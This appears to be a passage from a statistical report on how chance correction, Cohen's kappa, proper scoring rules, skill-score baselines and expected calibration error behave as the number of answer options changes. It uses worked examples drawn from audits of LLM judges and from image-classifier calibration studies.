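Some studies use several question formats and correct each one before averaging. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, trained models to recognize the effects of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The models had to tell from a text whether a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version had written it. After training, Qwen3-32B was right about 38% of the time when it labeled a single text, 61% when it chose between two texts and 60% when it chose among three. Chance is 50% with two texts and 33% with three, so the corrected scores for those formats are 0.22 and 0.40, although the accuracies are nearly equal. The corrected score for single texts is 0.07.

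Partial knowledge also affects this comparison. A model that always recognized the 4-bit text but could not tell the other two apart would score 0.50 with three texts and, if every pairing were equally common, 0.67 with two. Qwen3-32B did better with three texts than with two, so this effect can't explain its result.

Habits such as saying "yes" too often can also distort corrected scores. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something and later check their own output. Chance agreement differs between yes/no and multiple-choice checks, so they corrected the scores for each test separately. Mistral Large scored 0.64 when it had written an example of a concept and −0.44 when it had deliberately written a non-example. On a yes/no check, these scores correspond to 82% and 28% agreement. A habit of calling everything an example would produce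 this pattern, because it raises the first score and lowers the second. The average of the two scores, 0.10, is therefore more informative than either alone.

A model can also seem to lose knowledge when it has only become biased towards one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked models whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items in MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, up from 52%. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. It kept 49% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score before picking the highest one, to remove any constant preference for one answer.

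### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa applies the same correction to agreement between two raters, but calculates chance from how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater calls 40% of items "A" and the other calls 50% "A", they would both say "A" by chance on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of items. Summing these products over all labels gives pₑ. With K equally common labels, pₑ is 1/K.

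Kappa's main weakness is that it changes with the base rates even when the rater's ability doesn't. Suppose a spam filter correctly labels 90% of the spam and 90% of the real mail. Its agreement with the true labels is 90% regardless of how much of the mail is spam. If half of the mail is spam, pₑ is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If 5% is spam, pₑ rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.43.

Kappa can't measure agreement when one rater uses a single label, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes this problem with RewardBench, a test in which an AI judge picks the better of two answers. The standard loading program put the better answer first in every pair, so the right label was always "A". A judge that picked "A" 95% of the time would have 95% observed agreement and 95% chance agreement, so its kappa would be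 0. Every judge got a kappa of 0.000. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### The audit of AI judges

The main part of the same audit concerns MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs, choosing A, B or a tie. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges on 2,391 pairs. The judges matched the human label on 79% to 85% of the pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because MT-Bench has three balanced labels.

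That explanation can't be right, because with a chance level of one-third, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 and 85% gives 0.78. The reported kappa of 0.48 at 85% agreement would require a chance level of 71%.

The actual label frequencies are not nearly skewed enough for that. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) drew 400 MT-Bench comparisons, in which people chose A 158 times, B 145 times and a tie 97 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose A 214 times, B 174 times and a tie 12 times. These counts give a chance agreement (pₑ) of 37.6%. The judge's actual agreement was 66.0%, so kappa is 0.455, which matches the value Soumik reports. Across all the judges and prompts, chance agreement is between about 33% and 38%.

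The likely explanation is that Norman and colleagues calculated agreement and kappa on different items. They state that their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. Their kappas make sense only if those comparisons count. Five judges appear in both studies, and Soumik counted ties in both measures:

| Judge | Agreement without human ties (Norman and colleagues) | Kappa (Norman and colleagues) | Agreement with ties (Soumik) | Kappa (Soumik) |
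|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 65.0% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 65.0% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.45 | 66.0% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 63.5% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.44 | 58.0% | 0.36 |

For four of the five judges, the kappas nearly match, while the agreement figures differ by 17 to 19 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap in the audit is 38 points. About 17 of those points come from leaving out ties, and only the other 21 from correcting for chance. Without ties, the two labels are almost equally common, so chance agreement is about 50%, and 82.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.66.

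The audit's average gap between agreement and kappa was smaller on two other benchmarks, at about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The judges' error rates could explain this. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the error rate, and the judges were wrong on average 21% of the time on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gaps to a shift from balanced to imbalanced labels, but imbalance raises chance agreement, which would make the gap larger.

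Norman and colleagues are right that 85% agreement on MT-Bench sounds better than it is, and right to recommend reporting kappa alongside it. But a kappa of 0.48 doesn't show that a judge is poor, because people also disagree on these comparisons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of first-turn votes when ties were included, and people agreed with each other on 63%. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%.

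Correcting GPT-4's two figures for chance gives 0.49 with ties (chance 33%) and 0.70 without (chance 50%). The judge and the benchmark are the same, but leaving out ties removes 36% of the votes, mostly close calls. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses an even narrower selection from MT-Bench, the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which all human raters agreed. Chance correction can't make scores from these three selections comparable, because it adjusts for the number and frequency of the labels but not for how hard the items are.

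## What baseline should a probability forecast be scored against?

Accuracy can be corrected for chance using the score of a blind guess, but there is more than one way to guess blindly when forecasting probabilities. On a yes/no question, someone who knows nothing could always say 50%, always give the base rate, or pick 0% or 100% at random, and these strategies usually get different scores. The same forecasts can therefore look nearly perfect or worthless, depending on which baseline is used.

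### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score adds up the squared errors of all K probabilities:

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for option i, and oᵢ is 1 if that option occurred and 0 if it didn't. The average over a set of forecasts runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (complete certainty in wrong answers). *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced this form for weather forecasts. On yes/no questions, many people count only the error on "yes", which halves the score. The Brier scores in the first section are halved in this way. The rest of this report uses the full form, so a 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

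The log loss is the surprise of the outcome that occurred, log(1/p), where p is the probability the forecast gave that outcome. A forecast that gave 60% to the right answer has a log loss of 0.74 bits. The log score is the same number with a minus sign, so that higher is better. Unlike these two, the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining 40%. On a four-option question, it is 0.21 if the three wrong options share the 40% equally and 0.32 if one of them gets all of it.

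Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a score as proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than what they believe. Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gives the example of using the probability assigned to the actual outcome as the score. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80.

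To see why the Brier and log scores are proper, suppose that the true probabilities are qᵢ. The expected scores are

expected Brier score = (1 − Σ qᵢ²) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

expected log loss = Σ qᵢ log(1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

In both lines, the first part depends only on the question. The second part is zero if the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. The first part makes raw scores hard to compare across tasks, because even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities can't get below it.

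### The uniform baseline

A forecast that gives 1/K to every option gets the same Brier score whatever happens:

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K² = 1 − 1/K

A uniform forecast over K options has a Brier score, summed over the options, of 1 − 1/K. This is 0.50 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.90 with ten. If a forecast's Brier score is B, its skill score over this baseline is 1 − B/(1 − 1/K), which is 0 for a uniform forecast and 1 for a perfect one.

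The table shows the expected scores of a calibrated forecaster who gives 60% to one option and spreads the rest evenly. "Log skill" is the information gained over a uniform forecast, divided by the maximum possible gain, log₂ K.

| Options (K) | Brier score | Uniform forecast's Brier score | Brier skill | Information gained (bits) | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
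| 4 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 0.45 |

As K grows, the raw Brier score gets worse while the skill score improves. The skill score is the better guide to how much the forecaster knows. Average raw scores would make the forecaster look best on yes/no questions, where a 60% forecast is barely better than a coin toss. But the skill score doesn't measure how often the top answer is wrong, which is 40% of the time in every row.

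For a calibrated forecaster, log skill against a uniform baseline is one minus the average normalized entropy, so absurd extra options distort both. They also distort Brier skill. Adding eight such options to a yes/no question raises the Brier skill of a 60/40 forecast from 0.04 to 0.47, because the uniform baseline's Brier score rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

Skill scores remove the confusion caused by scaling the Brier score in different ways. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, uses a third version, which divides the score by the number of options, K. A uniform forecast then gets 0.25, 0.19 and 0.09 with two, four and ten options, so guessing seems to improve as options are added, whereas in Brier's version it seems to get worse. The skill score is the same in both versions because the K cancels. In scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, the function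 *brier_score_loss* has a setting for halving the score, with "auto" as the default. If a program halves the score for yes/no questions only, a blind guess gets 0.25 with two options and 0.67 with three.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the outcomes differ between groups of forecasts, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the base rates.

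Suppose it rains on 40 of 100 days. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 40 of the 100 days, and it rains on 28 of those (70%). On the other 60 days the forecaster gives a 20% chance, and it rains on 12 of them (20%).

- Uncertainty is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48.
- Reliability is 0.008. The 80% forecasts are 10 points too high, which adds 2 × 0.1² on 40% of the days, and the 20% forecasts are exactly right.
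- Resolution is 0.12. Rain is 30 points more common than average in the first group and 20 points less common in the second, so the sum is 0.4 × 2 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 2 × 0.2².

The Brier score is therefore 0.008 − 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.368. Miscalibration causes only about 2% of the total loss.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same numbers. It replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its group, here 70% and 20%, which gives a recalibrated Brier score of 0.36. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score (0.368 − 0.36), and resolution is the base-rate forecaster's score minus the recalibrated score (0.48 − 0.36). The method also works for other scores, including the log loss. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already extended the decomposition to proper scores in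 general, with any finite number of outcomes.

The uncertainty term is 1 − Σ bᵢ², where bᵢ is the base rate of outcome i. With K outcomes, it ranges from 0 to (K − 1)/K and grows as the base rates become more equal (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). The number of outcomes therefore sets only the upper limit. Ten equally common outcomes give an uncertainty of 0.90. If one of the ten occurs 91% of the time and the others 1% each, uncertainty falls to 0.17, below the 0.50 of a balanced yes/no task.

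Resolution also cannot exceed uncertainty. The rain forecaster's resolution of 0.12 would be modest on a task with ten balanced outcomes and impossible on a yes/no task with a 1% base rate, where uncertainty is 0.02. The skill over a base-rate forecast is (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty, which is 0.23 for the rain forecaster.

### Metaculus points and rare events

Metaculus uses the uniform baseline with the log score. If a forecaster gave probability p to the option that occurred, the "Baseline score" on a question with N options is

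100 × (ln p − ln(1/N)) / ln N

For yes/no questions this simplifies to 100 × (1 + log₂ p). A uniform forecast gets 0 points and a perfect one gets 100, whatever N is. A forecast that gives 60% to the right answer gets 26 points with two options, 63 with four and 78 with ten.

The formula gives a uniform forecast 0 and a perfect forecast 100 regardless of the number of options, but the penalties for mistakes vary with that number. Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1% on yes/no questions, so the worst possible score on them is −897, compared with −232 on questions with eight options. Most of the difference comes from dividing by ln N, where N is the number of options, because ln N is three times as large with eight options as with two. A single confident mistake on a yes/no question can therefore outweigh several on questions with more options.

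For questions about a continuous quantity, such as a price or a date, a perfect forecast would have an infinite log score, so it can't be used to set the scale. Metaculus instead chose a divisor that made average scores roughly match those on yes/no questions. Both averaged 13 points as of November 2023. Because Metaculus chose the scale to produce this match, the match isn't evidence about whether people are equally good at both kinds of question.

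The uniform baseline works badly when some outcomes are much more common than others. Suppose only 1% of a set of yes/no questions resolve "yes", and a forecaster says 1% every time. This forecaster gets 98.6 points on each "no" and −564 on each "yes", for an average of about 92. A calibrated forecaster who always gives 80% to one of the two answers, on questions where "yes" and "no" are equally common, averages 28. The second forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but scores lower than the first, who knows only the base rate.

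The statistician I. J. Good proposed the yes/no formula, without the factor of 100, in 1952. Hope and Korb (2004), in *A Bayesian Metric for Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms*, show the same problem with a lazy expert who diagnoses a disease that 10% of people have. The expert tells every patient, with 90% confidence, that they are healthy, and scores an average of 0.531 out of 1.

Replacing 1/N with b, the base rate of the outcome that occurred, fixes this problem. The forecaster then gains log₂(p/b) bits, so a forecaster who always gives the base rates gains zero bits, whether the base rate of "yes" is 1%, 10% or 50%.

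Metaculus also has a "Peer score", which uses other forecasters as the baseline. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the same question. If everyone says 1% on a rare event, everyone gets 0. No one has to estimate a base rate, and easy questions no longer give everybody high scores. However, a forecaster's score depends on how good the others are. The average over all participants is 0 on every question, so the Peer score can't measure whether the group does better on one kind of question than another.

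### The best uninformed forecast

No proper score can treat all uninformed forecasters alike, so the choice of baseline is unavoidable. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove this in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* for yes/no events and scores that average over individual forecasts. If someone knows only that an event has a 10% base rate, they should believe it has a 10% chance of happening. A strictly proper score must then reward a constant forecast of 10% more than a constant forecast of 50%, although neither forecast distinguishes one case from another.

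Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest that forecasters should have to beat the best unskilled forecast to be credited with skill. For the Brier score, Brier had already identified this as giving the event's observed frequency every time. In a sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so their skill over the best constant forecast was 0.55.

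Ferrer applies the same principle to several scores by dividing each by the score of the best system that ignores its input. A system with a result of 1 is no better than that baseline, and one with a result above 1 is worse. Dividing the log loss by the label entropy gives the normalized log loss. The forecaster who always says 1% has a log loss of 0.08 bits and a normalized log loss of 1.00. The 80% forecaster on balanced questions has a higher log loss, 0.72 bits, but a lower normalized log loss, 0.72.

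Ferrer's method also covers decisions whose errors carry different penalties. Suppose that 1% of cases are positive, the penalty for a missed positive is 50 and the penalty for a false alarm is 1. Always saying "no" gives an average penalty of 0.50 and always saying "yes" gives 0.99, so the baseline is 0.50. A detector that catches 80% of positives and raises a false alarm on 5% of negatives has an average penalty of 0.15, or 30% of the baseline.

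### Bits or percentages

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) recommends subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it. With the log score, the difference between two forecasters is the average number of bits that one gains over the other. Each extra bit means that the forecaster gave, on (geometric) average, twice as much probability to what happened. A percentage of the maximum gain can't be interpreted this way. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also prefers the log score for this reason and recommends including it in every evaluation of probability forecasts.

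Forecasters can rank differently depending on whether their gain is measured in bits or as a share of the label entropy. Perfect foresight about events with a 1% base rate gains only 0.08 bits per question, because there was so little uncertainty to remove, but this is 100% of the label entropy. The 80% forecaster on balanced questions gains 0.28 bits, which is 28% of the label entropy. The percentage is the right measure for comparing skill across tasks, while bits are right for comparing how much information users got from the forecasts.

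Wheatcroft also points out that forecasters usually can't reach the perfect score in the formula, so a skill of 50% on a noisy task may be close to the best possible.

### An early attempt to compare domains

Comparing performance in different domains was already one of the aims of Kononenko and Bratko (1991), in *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance*. They argued that a fair measure should exclude the influence of base rates. Their information score, as Hope and Korb describe it, looks only at the probability that the classifier gave to the right class:

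- If this probability, p, is at or above the base rate, b, the classifier earns log₂(p/b) bits.
- If it is below the base rate, the classifier loses log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b)) bits.

A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 60% scores 0.26 bits with two balanced classes and 2.58 bits with ten. A classifier that always gives the base rates scores 0.

The score isn't proper, however. With two balanced classes, a classifier that gives 80% to its preferred class gains 0.68 bits when it is right and loses 0.68 when it is wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, it averages 0.41 bits. If it claimed 100% every time, it would gain or lose a full bit and average 0.60, so the score rewards overconfidence. Hope and Korb make the closely related objection that certainty in a wrong answer should carry an infinite penalty, not just cancel out one right answer.

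Their replacement averages log(p/b) for the right class and log((1 − p)/(1 − b)) for each of the others. A forecast of the base rates scores 0, so a negative score means that the base rates would have made a better forecast. On one type of simulated data, three of the four learning algorithms they tested scored clearly below 0 after 50 training examples. The older score is still used. OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning results, includes a *kb relative information score*, which is Kononenko and Bratko's score divided by the label entropy.

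### Unstable and improper skill scores

When the baseline's score is nearly perfect, dividing by it magnifies small differences. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and the answer to only one is "yes". The base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.0198. A forecaster who is perfect on 99 questions but gives 90% to the wrong answer on the other scores 0.0162, which is a skill of only 0.18. On a test with 50 "yes" answers, the same mistake would give a skill of 0.97.

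If each of 100 questions has a 1% chance of resolving "yes", there is a 37% chance that none does. Forecasting the observed base rate is then perfect, so calculating the skill score would require dividing by zero.

Using the test's own base rates also creates an incentive to misreport. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that a Brier skill score stays proper if the base rate comes from other data, because the baseline is then a fixed number. If it comes from the test itself, the baseline depends on the outcomes, and the score is no longer proper.

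Measuring skill against the base rate in the test itself can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. For example, a forecaster may believe that each of two events has an independent 10% chance. If both or neither occur, the base-rate forecast is perfect and the skill score is undefined. The score is defined only if exactly one occurs, and then honest forecasts of 10% have a skill of −0.64, while forecasts of 50% have a skill of 0. The incentive to misreport shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With 100 such questions, the forecaster would do best by saying about 9.1% instead of 10%.

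On any single test, every forecaster's score is divided by the same number, so the skill score can't change their ranking. The problem matters more when someone trains or tunes a system to maximize average skill over many small tests.

Wheatcroft adds that skill scores can be biased in small samples even when nobody misreports. In his simplest example, two systems make equally accurate numerical predictions with independent errors. The expected skill of one over the other should be 0, but with N predictions it is −2/(N − 2), or −0.25 for ten predictions and −0.02 for 100. In simulations of yes/no forecasts, he found bias in the skill versions of both the Brier and log scores, but none in the plain differences between scores.

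### The base rate of a mixed set of questions

Using a base rate as the baseline also requires deciding which questions to group together. Suppose a benchmark combines two yes/no tasks of equal size, with base rates of 10% and 90%. A forecaster who can tell only which task a question comes from, and always gives that task's base rate, has a Brier score of 0.18. The combined base rate is 50%, which gives a baseline score of 0.50 and a skill of 0.64. Within each task, the same forecasts have zero skill. Baselines should therefore be calculated separately for each task before averaging.

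In forecasting tournaments, even the set of answer options can be arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman analyzed a geopolitical tournament in which questions had between two and five possible answers. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score requires every question to have the same number of options, so they added empty options with a probability of 0% to the questions that had fewer. The added options don't change the Brier score, but they do affect the decomposition's uncertainty term.

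Using uncertainty as the baseline also requires a base rate for "option A", which might mean a coup on one question and a rise in share prices on the next. With 100 yes/no questions about events that have a 1% base rate, uncertainty is 0.02 if "yes" always comes first. If the order is random, the correct answer is in each position about half the time, and uncertainty rises to about 0.50, although the questions and forecasts are the same. Merkle and Hartman average the results over many ways of matching up the options.

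In multiple-choice exams, the letters A to D have no meaning of their own, and if the right answer is equally likely to be in each position, the base-rate and uniform baselines are the same. They differ when labels keep their meaning from case to case, as "spam" and "not spam" do. The individual task's base rates are then the better choice.

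## Why do calibration errors from different label sets disagree?

Skill scores combine calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. To measure calibration alone, researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which has several versions. As the number of outcomes grows, the same behavior can look worse on one version and better on another.

### Computing ECE

To compute ECE, sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the accuracy and the average confidence, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

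ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 94% | 40 | 80% | 14 points |

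ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 14 = 9 points, or 0.09.

The model's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 73%, so overall it is only 5 points overconfident. ECE is higher because underconfidence can cancel overconfidence only within the same bin. If all 100 answers were in a single bin, ECE would be 0.05.

### Three versions for more than two outcomes

The calculation above gives the top-label error, which measures confidence calibration. This is the most common version, and "ECE" alone usually refers to it. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) object in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that it leaves out the other K − 1 probabilities. A doctor, for example, may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease.

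The class-wise error covers all K probabilities, one class at a time. For the class "setosa", for example, it groups cases by their predicted probability of setosa and compares that probability with how often the flowers in each group were setosa. It then averages the results over the K classes.

For cases that received the same complete forecast, the full-distribution error is the sum of the gaps between the K forecast probabilities and the K observed frequencies. In the earlier example, where the system forecasts 60/30/10 and the true frequencies are 60/10/30, the top-label error is 0, the class-wise error is (0 + 20 + 20)/3 ≈ 13 points, and the full-distribution error is 40 points.

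The class-wise error can still miss mistakes that the full-distribution error would reveal. For example, two forecasts might both give class A 30% but differ on the other classes. If A occurs 40% of the time after one and 20% after the other, and both are equally common, the class-wise calculation pools them and gives a frequency of 30%, which matches the forecast probability.

Researchers rarely measure the full-distribution error because it needs so much data. If every probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts over two outcomes, 286 over four and 92,378 over ten. Grouping predictions by forecast would therefore leave most groups empty in a ten-class task.

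The top-label error can miss miscalibration even on a yes/no task. Suppose a filter gives some messages a 10% chance of being spam, and 15% of them are spam. It gives an equal number a 90% chance, and 95% of those are spam. Both probabilities are 5 points too low, so the class-wise error is 0.05. But the filter's verdicts all have 90% confidence, and they are right 85% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second. That averages to 90%, so the top-label error is 0. Ferrer regrets that some studies use the top-label version for yes/no tasks, because the original ECE, which compares the probability of "yes" with its frequency, doesn't have this problem.

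### The fully confident guesser

A guesser who picks one of K equally common classes at random and always claims 100% confidence is right 1/K of the time, so the top-label calibration error is 1 − 1/K.

For any one class, the guesser forecasts 100% in 1/K of the cases, but the class occurs in only 1/K of those, which contributes (1/K) × (1 − 1/K) to the class-wise error. In the remaining cases the guesser forecasts 0%, but the class still occurs 1/K of the time, which contributes (1 − 1/K) × (1/K). The total is 2(K − 1)/K² for every class, so the average is the same.

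| Classes (K) | Top-label error | Class-wise error, averaged | Class-wise error, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 1.998 |

The guesser behaves the same way in every row, but as classes are added, its top-label error grows while its averaged class-wise error falls almost to zero.

The averaged error falls because nearly all the forecasts it covers are easy. With 1,000 classes, each guess comes with 999 forecasts of 0% for classes that occur 0.1% of the time, and those forecasts are almost right. With K classes, the averaged class-wise error can't exceed 2/K. The K forecasts for a case add up to 1, and so do the K outcomes, so the gaps between forecasts and outcomes can't add up to more than 2. The worst possible value with 1,000 classes is therefore 0.002, which would look excellent on a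 yes/no task.

Nixon and colleagues noticed that tiny probabilities can dominate the score when there are many classes. They suggest leaving out predictions below a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. This works well for the guesser, because only its forecasts of 100% remain, and their average gap is 1 − 1/K, the same as the top-label error. But the effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the number of classes. A threshold of 0.01 keeps every probability in a uniform forecast over ten classes and none in a uniform forecast over 1,000.

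The choice of error measure can also change how well a repair seems to work. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence on other data. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the top-label error from 0.067 to 0.015 (78%). When they computed the error separately for each class, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181 (19%). Pooling the classes had let overconfidence about some cancel underconfidence about others. Part of the remaining 0.181 may be due to chance, because splitting the data by class leaves few images in each bin.

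### Zero error without knowledge

A forecaster who always gives the base rates has zero calibration error on all three versions. With K balanced classes, this means giving each class a probability of 1/K. Ferrer concludes that developers should use calibration error only to decide whether to add a recalibration step, not to decide which of two systems is better.

Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, showed that a capable model can get a near-perfect class-wise error by hiding what it knows. An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Rahimi and colleagues divided all the logits by 1,000. This makes the probabilities almost equal but keeps their order, so the classifier still chooses the same answers. They tried it on image classifiers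 of the late 2010s:

| Dataset | Classes | Class-wise error before | Class-wise error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet 110) | 10 | 0.098 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet 110) | 100 | 0.416 | 0.0008 |
| ImageNet (ResNet 152) | 1,000 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| SVHN (ResNet 152) | 10 | 0.019 | 0.331 |

On CIFAR-100, the best genuine recalibration method only reduced the error to 0.186.

These figures must be sums over the classes, although the paper's formula divides by K. An average over 100 classes can't exceed 0.02, let alone reach 0.416. A reader who compared these sums with another study's averages could be off by a factor of 100.

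The results after the division mostly reflect the base rates. When every forecast is about 1/K, the summed error is the total distance between the base rates and 1/K. CIFAR-100 has the same number of test images in each class, so this distance is almost zero. SVHN's digits come from house numbers, where 1 is much more common than 9, and the distance is 0.33. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include 50 of each class, but the test used only half of them. A random half would contain more images of some classes than others, giving a distance of about 0.11, which matches the table.

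Top-label error detects the trick, because the classifier was right 71.5% of the time on CIFAR-100 but its confidence after the division was about 1%, so its top-label error would be about 0.70. But it doesn't detect real ignorance, so the forecaster who gave all 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope would still get a perfect score.

Rahimi and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to put the same number of cases in each bin. The almost equal probabilities then fall into different bins, revealing the large differences in how often the class occurs. With many classes, however, this method puts confident forecasts in the same bin as many forecasts near zero, so their errors can average out. For example, with 120 balanced classes and 15 bins, each class occurs in 0.8% of cases, but its top bin contains 6.7% of all cases.

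Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, where they ranked thousands of image classifiers by seven calibration measures. Most of the measures gave similar rankings, but the class-wise ones agreed less with the rest. On a dataset with 120 classes, the class-wise error with equal-sized bins tended to reverse the rankings from widely used measures. The disagreement was smaller with ten classes.

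### Harder tests leave more room for overconfidence

Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so average overconfidence can't exceed one minus accuracy. A model can be at most 5 points overconfident on average if its accuracy is 95%, but up to 40 points if its accuracy is 60%. Increasing K, the number of options, usually makes a test harder, so part of its effect on calibration error is due to lower accuracy.

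The limit on underconfidence depends on the number of options, K, because confidence can't fall below 1/K. At 95% accuracy, a model can be at most 45 points underconfident with two options and 85 points with ten. ECE can exceed the limit on average overconfidence if the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

Rahimi and colleagues tested the same network design, ResNet 110, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Before any recalibration, its top-label calibration error was 0.048 with ten classes and 0.185 with 100, almost four times as high. But its accuracy was 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on CIFAR-100, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 28.5 on CIFAR-100. If all of the error was overconfidence, it was 74% of the maximum possible on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100.

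On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the network's confidence implied an error rate of 1.6%, but the actual rate was 6.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the implied rate was 10% and the actual rate was 28.5%. The network understated its error rate by a factor of 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. By this measure, calibration was worse on CIFAR-10, even though its ECE was lower.

Dividing overconfidence by the error rate also gives the fully confident guesser a score of 1 for every K. But this ratio works badly when accuracy is nearly perfect. A model with 100% confidence and 99.9% accuracy also scores 1, although its confidence is only 0.1 percentage points too high. The plain gap between confidence and accuracy is the better measure for deciding how far to adjust a stated confidence.

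### Positive error from perfect calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost always gets an ECE above zero. Among 100 answers with 70% confidence, the number of right ones will rarely be exactly 70. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance deviations add up instead of canceling. In a bin of n answers with accuracy a, chance alone produces an average gap of about

0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

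For 100 answers at 70%, this is 3.7 points.

The number of options affects this error through the spread of confidence. On yes/no questions, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so it fills at most five of ten equally wide bins. With ten options it can run from 10% to 100% and fill nine, which leaves fewer answers in each. The next table gives the approximate ECE of perfectly calibrated models whose confidence spreads evenly over the possible range:

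| Questions | Two options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

A risk index with a calibration column could therefore rank a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 questions below a slightly miscalibrated one tested on 10,000. Chance adds less error for confident, accurate models. If a calibrated model gives all 1,000 of its answers 99% confidence, chance adds only about 0.0025 to its measured calibration error.

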